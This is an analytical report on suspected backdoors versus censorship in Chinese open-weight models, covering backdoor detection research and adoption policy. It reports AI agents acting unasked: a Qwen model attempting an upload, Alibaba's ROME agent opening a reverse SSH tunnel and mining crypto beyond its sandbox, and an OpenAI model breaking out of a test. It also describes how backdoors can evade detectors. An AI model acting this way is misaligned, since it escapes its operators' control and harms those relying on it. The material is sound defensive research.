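
Check Point also replayed the session from an earlier step, when the model was checking which transfer programs the machine had. Swapping the order of "curl" and "wget" in that check changed how often the model later wrote a network command with curl. The words mean the same in either order, so the behaviour seems to depend partly on superficial patterns in the text. This is more typical of a habit than of a trigger someone chose to identify a target.

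Both experiments began after the model had started to use a tool. Check Point acknowledged this, and Wes considers it the main limit of the replays. They can't show how often the model would start an upload when it has only been asked for a detection rule. The same limit applies to Cohere's prefilled tests. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model acted unsafely but doesn't prove it has a backdoor. He would still withhold broad autonomy from the model until someone investigates further.

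### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba had already disclosed a stranger incident. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, they were training an agent called ROME when it set off the organisation's internal security alarms. The agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency, using a computer's processing power to earn digital money.

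It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel. SSH is a standard way to log in to a distant computer, and firewalls usually block such logins from outside. A reverse tunnel gets around this because the protected machine makes the connection itself and keeps it open, which lets an outside computer use it to get in. Axios calls this a "hidden backdoor", which here means a way into a machine, not a triggered behaviour in the model's weights.

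The researchers wrote that these events were "not triggered by prompts requesting tunneling or mining" and took place outside the limits of the intended sandbox. In response, they tightened the restrictions on the agent and changed its training.

ROME's behaviour was more alarming than anything Cohere recorded. If an outside company had found the same tunnel in a released Alibaba model, many people would have taken it as proof of espionage. The researchers could rule out an instruction in the prompt because they controlled the training and had its records. Their account could be incomplete, but they had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

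The ROME incident makes it more plausible that the Qwen model's attempted upload was unintended, since training at an Alibaba-affiliated group has apparently produced attack-like behaviour that nobody asked for. The two incidents may still have had different causes. ROME's developers noticed its behaviour during training and could correct it, whereas Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was already available for anyone to download.

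### The tests that would have settled it

Cohere's logs show that a released model can try to contact an outside server without being asked, and that its reasoning may give no warning. They don't show whether Qwen does this more often than other models. Franzen notes that Cohere has published no equivalent results for its own models, American models such as gpt-oss, or other Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi.

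An outsider could make that comparison by giving each model the original task from the beginning, with no text supplied, and counting the uploads. If uploads occurred once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher would need about 300,000 attempts per model for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That would be expensive but possible, and the rate measured on this task might be higher. If American models occasionally tried to save files to Amazon's servers, the case that Qwen's behaviour is an ordinary habit from training would be much stronger.

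The researcher could also connect the test machine to a simulated internet where the upload appears to succeed, and leave some fake passwords in the temporary folder. A model that was repeating a command from its training would probably send the placeholder and then stop or return to the task. If the Qwen model regularly went on to send the passwords, the harmless explanation would be much harder to believe.

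Neither experiment could prove who was responsible. The decisive test would be to search Alibaba's training data for the bucket's name and the string "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123". If both appeared in the logs of an ordinary simulated workplace, the incident would almost certainly be an accident. If they appeared in examples that someone had written to teach the model to send files out, it would be sabotage. Alibaba Cloud's records could also show whether the bucket ever existed and who owned it. If the search found nothing, the question would remain open, because the model may have made up the address.

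Only Alibaba can run that search, and outsiders would need some way to check the result. Franzen asked Alibaba and the Qwen team for comment on the day of Cohere's announcement and had no reply by publication. Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, wrote on 15 November that nobody had shown why the model did it.

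## What examining a model's weights can and cannot show

Outsiders can't search Alibaba's training data, but they can download Qwen's weights and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. Several research groups have looked for hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by searching for traces in these activations or in training text the model can reproduce.

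### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A hidden behaviour has to be rare to stay hidden, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses this rarity to detect it. An ordinary collection of prompts will almost never include the trigger, so a second model that learns to imitate the suspect model on those prompts will pick up the normal behaviour and miss the hidden one.

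The investigator starts with an anchor, which is a public model assumed to be clean. The suspect reads about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, and the investigator records its activations at the end of each one. The anchor then trains on the same prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Finally, both models read a new and wider set of prompts, and each prompt *x* gets a score:

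score(x) = sum over all layers of the distance between the suspect's activations and the trained anchor's

A high score means the suspect is computing something the anchor could not learn from ordinary prompts. A second version compares the directions of the two lists of numbers and ignores their size. The researchers express both as z-scores, the number of standard deviations a prompt's score lies above the average for harmless prompts.

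In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that set off the backdoor scored 40 on distance and 204 on direction. An investigator who didn't know the trigger would not have had those prompts, but related ones stood out too. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 on direction, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3, although neither kind set off the backdoor. Someone reading the high-scoring prompts could have worked out the trigger from these two kinds.

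The table gives some of the results, with the distance score first and the direction score second. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should get a normal answer.

| Model and hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Voldemort quotations | 40.4 / 204.3 | 3.0 / 3.7 |
| Gemma 2, deliberate underperformance | 20.2 / 26.3 | 4.1 / 3.4 |
| Llama 2, hostile sentence after a deployment marker | 11.4 / 14.9 | 3.9 / 6.1 |
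| Qwen2.5, political slant for federal officials | 4.8 / 7.0 | 3.0 / 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 4.3 / 5.0 | −0.6 / −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, political censorship | 1.8 / 0.9 | 0.4 / −0.3 |

The Gemma model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. An investigator wouldn't have the password, but ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 11 and 13 without it, so the method would still have drawn attention to the right kind of task.

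The output is a ranking for a person to read, and it comes with no false-alarm rate. The researchers divided their test prompts into 518 groups and treated a z-score above 1.645 as unusual. In a clean model, about 5 per cent of the groups, or 26, would exceed that threshold by chance. Nobody knows how often a person reading those 26 would see a trigger that isn't there.

### Whether censorship looks different inside a model

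Chinese political subjects scored higher than any other group in Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had censored and the researchers had not altered. In the DeepSeek model, those subjects did not reach the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the censorship signal as substantially weaker than that from any of their backdoored models.

For Qwen, the trigger scores of the weakest planted backdoor were only slightly higher than those of Alibaba's censorship, at 4.8 and 7.0 against 4.3 and 5.0. That backdoor made a model favour redistributing wealth when the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Subtracting the scores for near misses reverses the order, leaving 1.8 and 3.3 for the backdoor and 4.9 and 5.3 for the censorship, so the censorship was more sharply defined by that measure.

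Much of the remaining difference may come from the choice of anchor. For the backdoors they planted in Qwen2.5, the researchers used the original Qwen2.5 as the anchor, so the two models differed in little besides the backdoor. For the censorship, they used the base model, so the two models differed in everything Alibaba's tuning had changed. Scores for harmless prompts varied nearly three times as much as in the Harry Potter experiment, which makes any one subject harder to pick out.

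The researchers also repeated two of the backdoor experiments with an anchor from Meta's Llama family. The backdoors had not changed, but the trigger scores fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4, below the score for Qwen's censorship.

The way the team made its backdoors probably also made them easier to find. About 5 per cent of the training examples paired the trigger with the payload, and roughly as many paired near misses with normal answers, which taught the model exactly which inputs should produce the payload. The team kept training until the behaviour was reliable. Casademunt and colleagues chose real censorship for their experiments partly because planted behaviour can be confined to a narrow part of a model, where even a poor detector might find it.

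The DeepSeek result says even less about censorship. The appendix identifies the model as a 7-billion-parameter base checkpoint older than Qwen2.5. A base model has not been through the tuning that gave R1 its stock replies, so a weak signal is what anyone should expect. (The appendix also calls the Qwen model a base model in one place and a tuned one in another, so the DeepSeek label may be wrong.)

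These results therefore don't show that censorship and backdoors look different inside a model. A fair comparison would train both into copies of the same model, with the same number of examples, and use the same anchor for each.

### When the developer is the suspect

A clean anchor matters most when the investigator distrusts the original developer. For a tampered copy such as BadSeek, Alibaba's release is an ideal anchor. If Alibaba is the suspect, the model's closest relatives also come from Alibaba, and an implant that entered during pretraining would be in the base model too. Comparing the two could then cancel out the implant. An anchor from another company avoids this problem but weakens the signal. With the Llama anchor, the direction score put no relevant group in the top ten for one of the two backdoors.

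A saboteur could also train a model to evade the method. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by penalising the Harry Potter model whenever its activations strayed from the anchor's, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version with a mild penalty, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, and the Harry Potter prompts dropped from first place to 31st. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor worked 13 per cent of the time and the prompts dropped to 86th, so either version could be enough for a saboteur who wanted to spoil one program in ten.

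Sabotaged code is also hard to detect with this method, which scores the model before it writes anything. A model asked to build a website might write normal code for hundreds of tokens and introduce a flaw only at the login check. The researchers acknowledge that they could miss behaviour that begins deep in an answer. They also tested only models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than R1.

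### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, doesn't need a clean related model for comparison. Language models tend to memorise training examples, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner uses this by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then sampling its output under 510 different settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

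Software then collects the strings that keep recurring and tests each one for signs that it is a trigger. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and have little connection to the rest of the prompt. (Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next.) A trigger also makes the model's output less varied and moves it away from the normal answer. The scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

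The team tested this method on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the failures, either the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings, or the search selected another memorised string instead, such as part of the hostile sentence.

There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". One of the five successes on insecure code came from a fragment of programming text that looked nothing like the real trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code, but a scrap of bad code might do the same to a clean model, and the published check on clean models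 covers only the test for fixed sentences.

For insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm only if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. Neither R1's result for the Tibetan control system nor Qwen3-Coder's for the American contractor would raise an alarm, because both increases were below 50 per cent.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one of several defences, because it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner may also fail when a model has not memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 random passages from their Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*. They used simpler sampling than Microsoft's, so this was not a full test of the scanner. Their own score ranked that passage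 second of the 512, which suggests the two methods could work well together.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. A model that sabotages code written for an American agency would have this kind of trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested a much easier version of the problem, in which the investigator already knows the payload and needs only to find the trigger. They found it in toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

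### Probes and audits

A probe, the kind of simple classifier Frank used to study censorship, can also detect when a backdoor activates. Matsuoka cites work in which probes did this in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples contained nothing about the trigger.

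This is very good performance for a monitor, but the probe can respond only if someone uses the trigger, so it would not help a buyer check a model before installing it. A probe could also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 1,000, and a company handled a million requests for every one that contained the trigger, staff would face about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Matsuoka adds that the probes may not work on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

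Casademunt and colleagues ran one of the few tests on behaviour that researchers did not plant. They trained probes on truthfulness data unrelated to China, then used them to detect false answers from the censored Qwen3 models. The probes were about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answer, and used less compute. Lies about known historical facts may be easier to recognise than weak code, because a model can write weak code without representing it as false.

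Activity that accompanies a trigger does not necessarily produce the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features could stop it. An investigator who found a feature for "American government" inside Qwen would still have to show that the feature made the model's code worse.

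An audit combines many such tools, chosen by the investigators. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The buyer of a Chinese open-weight model has an intermediate level of access, with the weights but not the training data. The experiment also did not include a model without a hidden objective, so it could not show how often a determined team would wrongly conclude that such a model had one.

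### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

A better detector might overcome many of these problems, but there are mathematical limits to what any detector can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets anyone who has it reverse the model's decision by making a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

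More exactly, the backdoored model *h* gives each input *x* one of two labels, −1 or 1. The key turns *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which:

h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input.

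Their first theorem applies to any such classifier, but only if the investigator can do no more than send it inputs and see the answers. Like most of modern cryptography, the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a routine that checks each input for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of the key can produce. If the signature is valid, the routine controls the output. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual.

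The theorem does not imply that the checking routine is hidden from someone who reads the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to find there. But an investigator who found the routine would know that the model had a backdoor without knowing an input that activates it.

The second theorem is stronger because it holds even if the investigator has all the weights and the training data. But it applies to a much narrower class of models, which have a single hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker tampers only with how those numbers are drawn. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and a version for a second type of network relies on a different hard problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026)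 points out that the investigator needs to know what the honest random numbers would look like, and no formula describes this for the weights of a pretrained model.

Later work comes closer to covering language models, but not the ones people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger guarantee to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call such constructions "far from practical". Their own theorem covers deep networks and holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power, but it requires a random first layer that stays frozen during training, whereas language models like Qwen learn their first layer.

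So none of these theorems proves that Alibaba could hide a backdoor in Qwen from someone who has the weights. But the first suggests that testing a model only through its developer's API could miss a backdoor, since choosing the next token is also a kind of classification and a large network could easily contain a signature check.

A signature would be an awkward trigger for sabotaging an American agency's code, because the agency's requests would never contain one. The attacker would have to put one in something else the model reads, such as a web page or a file. A backdoor that responded to the agency's ordinary requests would need a trigger that already appears in them, and a tester could write similar requests. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that backdoors made by poisoning training data, the method used in nearly all experiments on language models, would usually not meet their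 standard of undetectability.

Retraining a suspect model may not solve the problem. The same paper proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives exactly the same answers as before but its weights don't change under ordinary further training. An investigator might notice that the training had no effect, which would itself be suspicious.

### Test implants and real ones

Researchers know whether these detectors work because they planted the backdoors themselves or took them from colleagues who had. They often reuse the same few examples. Hubinger's group created the model that repeats a hostile sentence in 2024, and it was used again in the Microsoft tests, in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests and in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). That paper's second test model answers normally but works a fact about whales into its answer when it is given a code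 word.

Poisoned examples also made up a large share of the training data for these implants. Half of Microsoft's training examples for the hostile sentence contained the trigger, as did a fifth of the prompts for the whale model. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretrained model, the poison was a tiny fraction of the training data. A scanner that depends on memorised poison could do much worse on an implant of that kind, so a clean result is little evidence that a model doesn't have one.

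Even a successful detection would not establish motive. Haselhorst and colleagues ran their comparison on a Llama 2 model and its base as a control, and Chinese political subjects did not stand out. This suggests that the signal in Qwen comes from Alibaba's tuning in particular, not from tuning in general. The researchers accept that they cannot tell from the signal whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, although elsewhere in the appendix they write of "high confidence" that someone did. China's published rules show that the censorship was deliberate, but no known document explains why Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for an American contractor.

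## Whether the difference should change an adoption decision

A contractor that has to choose a coding model this month can't wait for someone to find out why Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for Americans. The difference between censorship and sabotage matters to a buyer only if it would accept one but not the other, or would need a different safeguard for each. A school that would reject a model for teaching false history has no reason to also search its weights for a backdoor.

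### Harm, measurement and remedy

| Question | Trained-in censorship | Unknown implant |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it harm? | Anyone who relies on the model for a restricted subject | Whomever the implanter chose, and their customers |
| Can a buyer measure it before use? | Roughly, with questions the buyer can already answer | No, because a clean test covers only the inputs in the test |
| Is there a remedy? | Several reduce it, though none removes it completely | None that a buyer can confirm has worked |

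Censorship can be measured with a short list of questions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature inside R1 and another inside Qwen3 that correspond to agreement with the Chinese government. It measured how these features affected the models' answers using just 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Taiwan's status and the origins of the coronavirus. A school could ask a model similar questions in an afternoon and get a fair idea of whether it was suitable for a history class.

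### How far a buyer can reduce censorship

The easiest remedy is a longer prompt. Casademunt and colleagues put 16 general questions with truthful answers before each sensitive question. R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B then gave many more correct facts, with fewer refusals and falsehoods. Examples of ordinary chat also helped the smaller Qwen3 models, so the method may work partly by filling the model's context with other conversation.

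A buyer who has the weights can also retrain the model. Training on ordinary chat examples made the Qwen3 models more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. A company that customises Qwen with another Chinese model's output could therefore make the problem worse, even if the training data never mentions China. People have also trained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, or edited or removed the weights most closely associated with censorship (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). Both methods reduced refusals and kept most of the model's ability.

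No technique that Casademunt and colleagues tried got rid of false answers entirely. They also cite Rager and colleagues, who found that models others had already "decensored" gave refusals in line with party policy. So a buyer should test the retrained copy and not rely on its description.

The experiment that Albergotti reported in July 2026, under a headline about undoing censorship, is often less relevant to buyers than it sounds. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, had DeepSeek V4 Flash work on finance problems and trained another model on the results. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, as cgorlla, identifies the other model as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT was checking whether an American model would pick up censorship from a Chinese one, and had not removed censorship from the Chinese model.

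CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a foreign one, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and foreign subjects differed by about 45 points, but every model trained on its output stayed within one point of the original American model.

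This is useful to a bank that wants to learn from DeepSeek's financial reasoning without acquiring its politics. It is much less relevant to a product built directly on a Chinese model's weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2. Gorlla expected censorship to transfer more easily when both models come from Chinese developers, and planned to test that next.

### What a clean political test leaves open

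Albergotti inferred from CTGT's result that the spread of Chinese models is a smaller security risk than some people believe. But CTGT measured political answers, and a model can answer political questions well and still carry an implant that responds to a date or a contractor's name.

CTGT's method might protect against such an implant for a different reason. It starts with someone else's weights, and the trigger would probably never appear in training on ordinary finance problems, as with Haselhorst and colleagues' imitation models. The political test would add nothing to this protection. The method would also fail against a weakness that shows up in everyday output, as R1's coding biases may have done in the Llama model that CrowdStrike tested.

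Researchers can measure how much of a known trait passes from one model to another. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), they weakened a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, had it answer only harmless prompts, and trained a second model on the answers. They then calculated:

transfer ratio = change in the second model's behaviour ÷ change in the first model's behaviour

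A ratio of 0 means that nothing transferred, and 1 means that everything did. A similar calculation for CTGT's experiment gives at most about 0.02 (1 ÷ 45), if the American original treated Chinese and foreign subjects alike. Nobody can calculate the ratio for an unknown implant, because finding the denominator requires knowing what the implant does.

### Equal flaw rates and unequal losses

Whether a security flaw was planted deliberately affects a buyer's expected loss, because that loss depends partly on how likely reviewers are to miss the flaw and how likely an attacker is to use it. People who set intent aside argue that a flaw is equally dangerous whoever caused it, which is true of a single flaw once an intruder has found it.

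Imagine 100 defence contractors, each with one seriously flawed login page that a model wrote. In one case all the flaws are accidents, and in the other someone planted them. Then:

expected loss = flawed pages × share that pass review × chance that someone exploits each × cost of a breach

All the figures below are invented.

| | Accidental flaws | Planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed pages | 100 | 100 |
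| Share that pass review | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that someone exploits each | 5% | 50% |
| Expected breaches | 1 | 35 |
| Total loss at $10 million a breach | $10 million | $350 million |
| Average loss per contractor | $100,000 | $3.5 million |

The flaw rates are identical, but planted flaws lead to 35 times as many breaches. Reviewers miss 3.5 times as many planted flaws, since a saboteur would pick a kind that is hard to spot. The planted flaws they miss are also 10 times as likely to be exploited, because an ordinary intruder has to find each accidental flaw, while the saboteur already knows what to look for and may be able to use the same method on every contractor. All 35 breaches could therefore happen in one night.

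A contractor doesn't know which column it is in. If it puts the chance of planted flaws at 1 per cent, its expected loss is:

0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $3,500,000 = $134,000

A possible implant, though unlikely, accounts for $35,000 of that total, about a quarter. If the probability of an implant rose to 2.8 per cent, the implant would account for half.

The result depends a lot on who the buyer is. If the buyers were 100 hotels instead of the contractors, and the saboteur had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploiting each surviving flaw, the expected number of breaches from planted flaws would drop to 0.07, well below the number expected from accidental ones. A hotel should worry more about ordinary mistakes, unless a criminal discovers the planted flaw and uses it on everyone.

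Accidental flaws are also less scattered than the example assumes. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, and anyone can download an open-weight model, have it write a thousand login pages and study what it usually gets wrong. Hirundo broke into most of Qwen3-Coder's apps with existing attacks. If this kind of study raised the chance of exploitation from 5 to 25 per cent, accidental flaws would cost each contractor $500,000, and planted ones would cost only seven times as much.

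### The case for taking the same precautions

Even a buyer who accepts this arithmetic has no reliable way to tell whether a flaw was planted. So whatever the contractor suspects about the developer, it has to review the code, restrict what the model and its code can reach, and test the model under its own name and in its own setting.

This is close to what practitioners recommend. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who thinks safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. In a webinar, Booz Allen's researchers advised companies to find out which models they are already running and to test each one on realistic scenarios before relying on it. For a contractor, that means comparing code the model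 writes under the contractor's real name with code it writes under several neutral names. If the code under the real name is consistently worse, the contractor has a reason to stop using the model, even if it doesn't know why the code is worse.

However, some of these precautions work better against one cause than the other. Suppose better review halves the number of accidental flaws that get through but still misses planted ones. The contractor's expected loss falls from $134,000 to $84,500, and the possible implant now accounts for 41 per cent of it. If the contractor instead keeps the login pages on an isolated network, so that a breach costs a tenth as much, the expected loss falls to $13,400 whatever the cause. A buyer who can't tell accident from sabotage should therefore make limiting damage the first priority and code review the second.

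The argument for equal precautions is weaker when the buyer has not yet chosen a model. A Booz Allen researcher said Chinese models cost 16 cents for every dollar spent on leading American ones, and warned that extra security work later would reduce the saving. A contractor that now spends $100,000 a year on an American model would save $84,000 by switching. With the invented losses above, a 1 per cent chance of an implant would add $34,000 to its expected loss, and a chance of about 2.5 per cent would cancel the saving. This assumes that the two models make equally many accidental mistakes and that the American one has no implant. Nobody can estimate the probability of an implant precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 2.5 per cent.

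If an intruder steals a weapon design from a contractor, the government and the people who depend on the weapon suffer most of the harm. A contractor that considers only its own losses will accept more risk than the government would, which is a good reason for the government to set the rule.

### A translation tool

A hotel that uses a foreign model to translate menus and guests' messages faces little risk from either censorship or sabotage. If it runs the model offline and a person reads the output, the worst likely result is a bad translation.

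Censorship becomes the main concern when the text is political, but it may not be a serious one. Naseh and colleagues found no sign of censorship when R1 translated articles on restricted subjects. A publisher could check its own model by having bilingual readers count omissions and softened phrases in 50 translated passages about Tibet and Taiwan and 50 about other disputed places. If the Tibet and Taiwan passages had no more of these problems than the others, the publisher could reasonably use the model.

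A foreign ministry that translates confidential messages is an exception. Another government might gain from a mistranslation in one important document, and officials who can't read the original wouldn't notice. The ministry should give more weight to the risk of sabotage than the publisher does, and have a second model or a human translator check anything important.

### A news or education chatbot

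Censorship matters more than sabotage for a school chatbot that can only display text. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, one question in 500 touches on a restricted subject, and the model answers 40 per cent of those falsely, it will mislead someone 40 times a month. That harm is close to certain, whereas a saboteur would gain little from such a chatbot.

Refusals would do less damage than invented answers, because a pupil who gets no answer can look elsewhere. The Qwen3 models' answers vary, so the same pupil could get a correct account one day and an invented one the next. A teacher who tried the question once might see only the correct account, so schools should ask a model each test question several times.

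The operator could pass questions about China to another model, or give the chatbot a reliable article to answer from. R1 summarised sensitive articles as faithfully as it translated them. If a good uncensored model costs only a little more, the simplest choice is to use it. The operator should also stop the chatbot from sending executable code to pupils' browsers. BadSeek showed that it takes little work to make a model insert a script into a web page, and this safeguard works against a tampered copy of any model.

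### A coding agent at a defence contractor

Security comes first for the contractor. A foreign intelligence service has an obvious reason to attack it, the agent may have access to valuable files, and reviewers will not catch every flaw. The code experiments already give the contractor some reason to expect worse results when a prompt names it, so it can turn the model down without believing there is an implant. The possibility of an implant is a further reason, and no test the contractor can run will rule it out.

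Censorship is a smaller problem but can still interrupt work. One of Booz Allen's researchers described a company that suffers a breach and then finds its model refuses to read the logs. A contractor that tracks Chinese hackers could run into this problem, but it can discover most such refusals in a rehearsal and send those tasks to a different model.

The contractor also has good alternatives, including American models it can run on its own computers. By avoiding Qwen, it gives up some savings, but it can get most of the same capabilities elsewhere. If it wants to try a Chinese model anyway, it could use one for throwaway prototypes on an isolated machine, as long as nobody copies the code into a finished product.

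### What confusing the two problems costs

In the same webinar, a Booz Allen researcher argued that a defence company would probably not hire a programmer who filled LinkedIn with posts supporting the Chinese Communist Party and refused tasks that went against the party's policies, and questioned using a Chinese model that does the same.

But the programmer chose to write those posts, while the law left the model's developer little choice. The refusals are a fair reason not to use the model for tasks it refuses, but they are no reason for a hotel to stop using it to translate menus.

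Treating censorship as proof of sabotage can also stop companies from running tests that would answer their questions. Gorlla told Albergotti that firms in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis", partly because they fear that inherited censorship could distort a model's output, such as its assessment of risk in the Chinese property market. A bank could test for this by comparing the model's assessments of Chinese developers with its assessments of similar companies elsewhere. But the bank may not run this test if its managers treat the question as part of a general suspicion that nobody can resolve.

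Security teams could also lose a useful tool. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Analysts can check a model's explanation of malicious code against the code itself, and the model needs no access to working systems. A rule that barred Chinese models from all security work would have made that investigation harder and added little protection.

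The opposite confusion is more dangerous for sensitive users. A hotel can reasonably treat the lack of a documented backdoor as good enough, but a weapons contractor can't, because its own name could be the trigger. A seller's demonstration that a model now discusses Tiananmen freely shouldn't reassure the contractor either, since it shows that the seller has fixed the censorship, which is easy to test, but not that the model has no backdoor.

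### Labels, limits by use and a general ban

The best argument for a general ban is that it works without anyone having to predict how a company's use of a model will change. Limits based on use require people to know which model they have and to keep it in its original role. A company might install a translation tool and connect it to its customer records a year later. In their report for the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen point to DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Farmers, builders, police forces and power companies were using its drones by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen also warn that cheap access may not last, since some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Smalley quotes, expects companies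 and utilities to "ignore security and safety issues" when a product costs less up front.

A ban by country would also be very expensive. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Much of the work done with them probably wouldn't interest a foreign intelligence service. The ban also wouldn't protect against tampered copies of American models.

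Labels and limits by use let each buyer respond to the problem it has. A school that learns its chatbot runs on Qwen knows to test the history answers, and a contractor whose coding assistant runs on Qwen knows to replace it. Both need accurate records of which models are inside each product, like the AI "bill of materials" that the House committees recommend. Without such records, the chairmen's objection would be correct, because nobody would know where to apply limits by use.

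The American government's main restriction so far falls between the two approaches. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dated 24 July and published on 20 October. Federal civilian agencies must remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its technology. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), private businesses and individuals may still use them.

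Most of the risks that DHS listed come from DeepSeek's own app and servers, which collect users' data and keep it where Chinese authorities can demand it. The department added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A copy of R1 that translates documents on an agency's offline computer avoids the risks of the app and servers, and any malware or vulnerability in it would have little opportunity to do harm, but the order appears to cover it. The order still allows an agency to write software with Qwen3-Coder, the model with the strongest evidence that it writes weaker code for American customers.

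John Moolenaar's proposed No Adversarial AI Act would close that gap. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes it as a ban on all AI models from foreign adversaries in federal computer systems. According to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, the administration could also consider procurement bans that cover private companies serving the government. A rule this broad is reasonable for software development and for agents with access to sensitive files, because the public would bear much of the loss and agencies can buy other models. For an offline translator, the rule's drawbacks outweigh the protection it provides.

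DHS does allow exceptions, but an agency had to request one within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a critical part of its work. That test measures how much the agency needs the model. To judge the danger, officials would also have to ask what the model can access, who checks its output, and whether a foreign government would gain anything by corrupting it.
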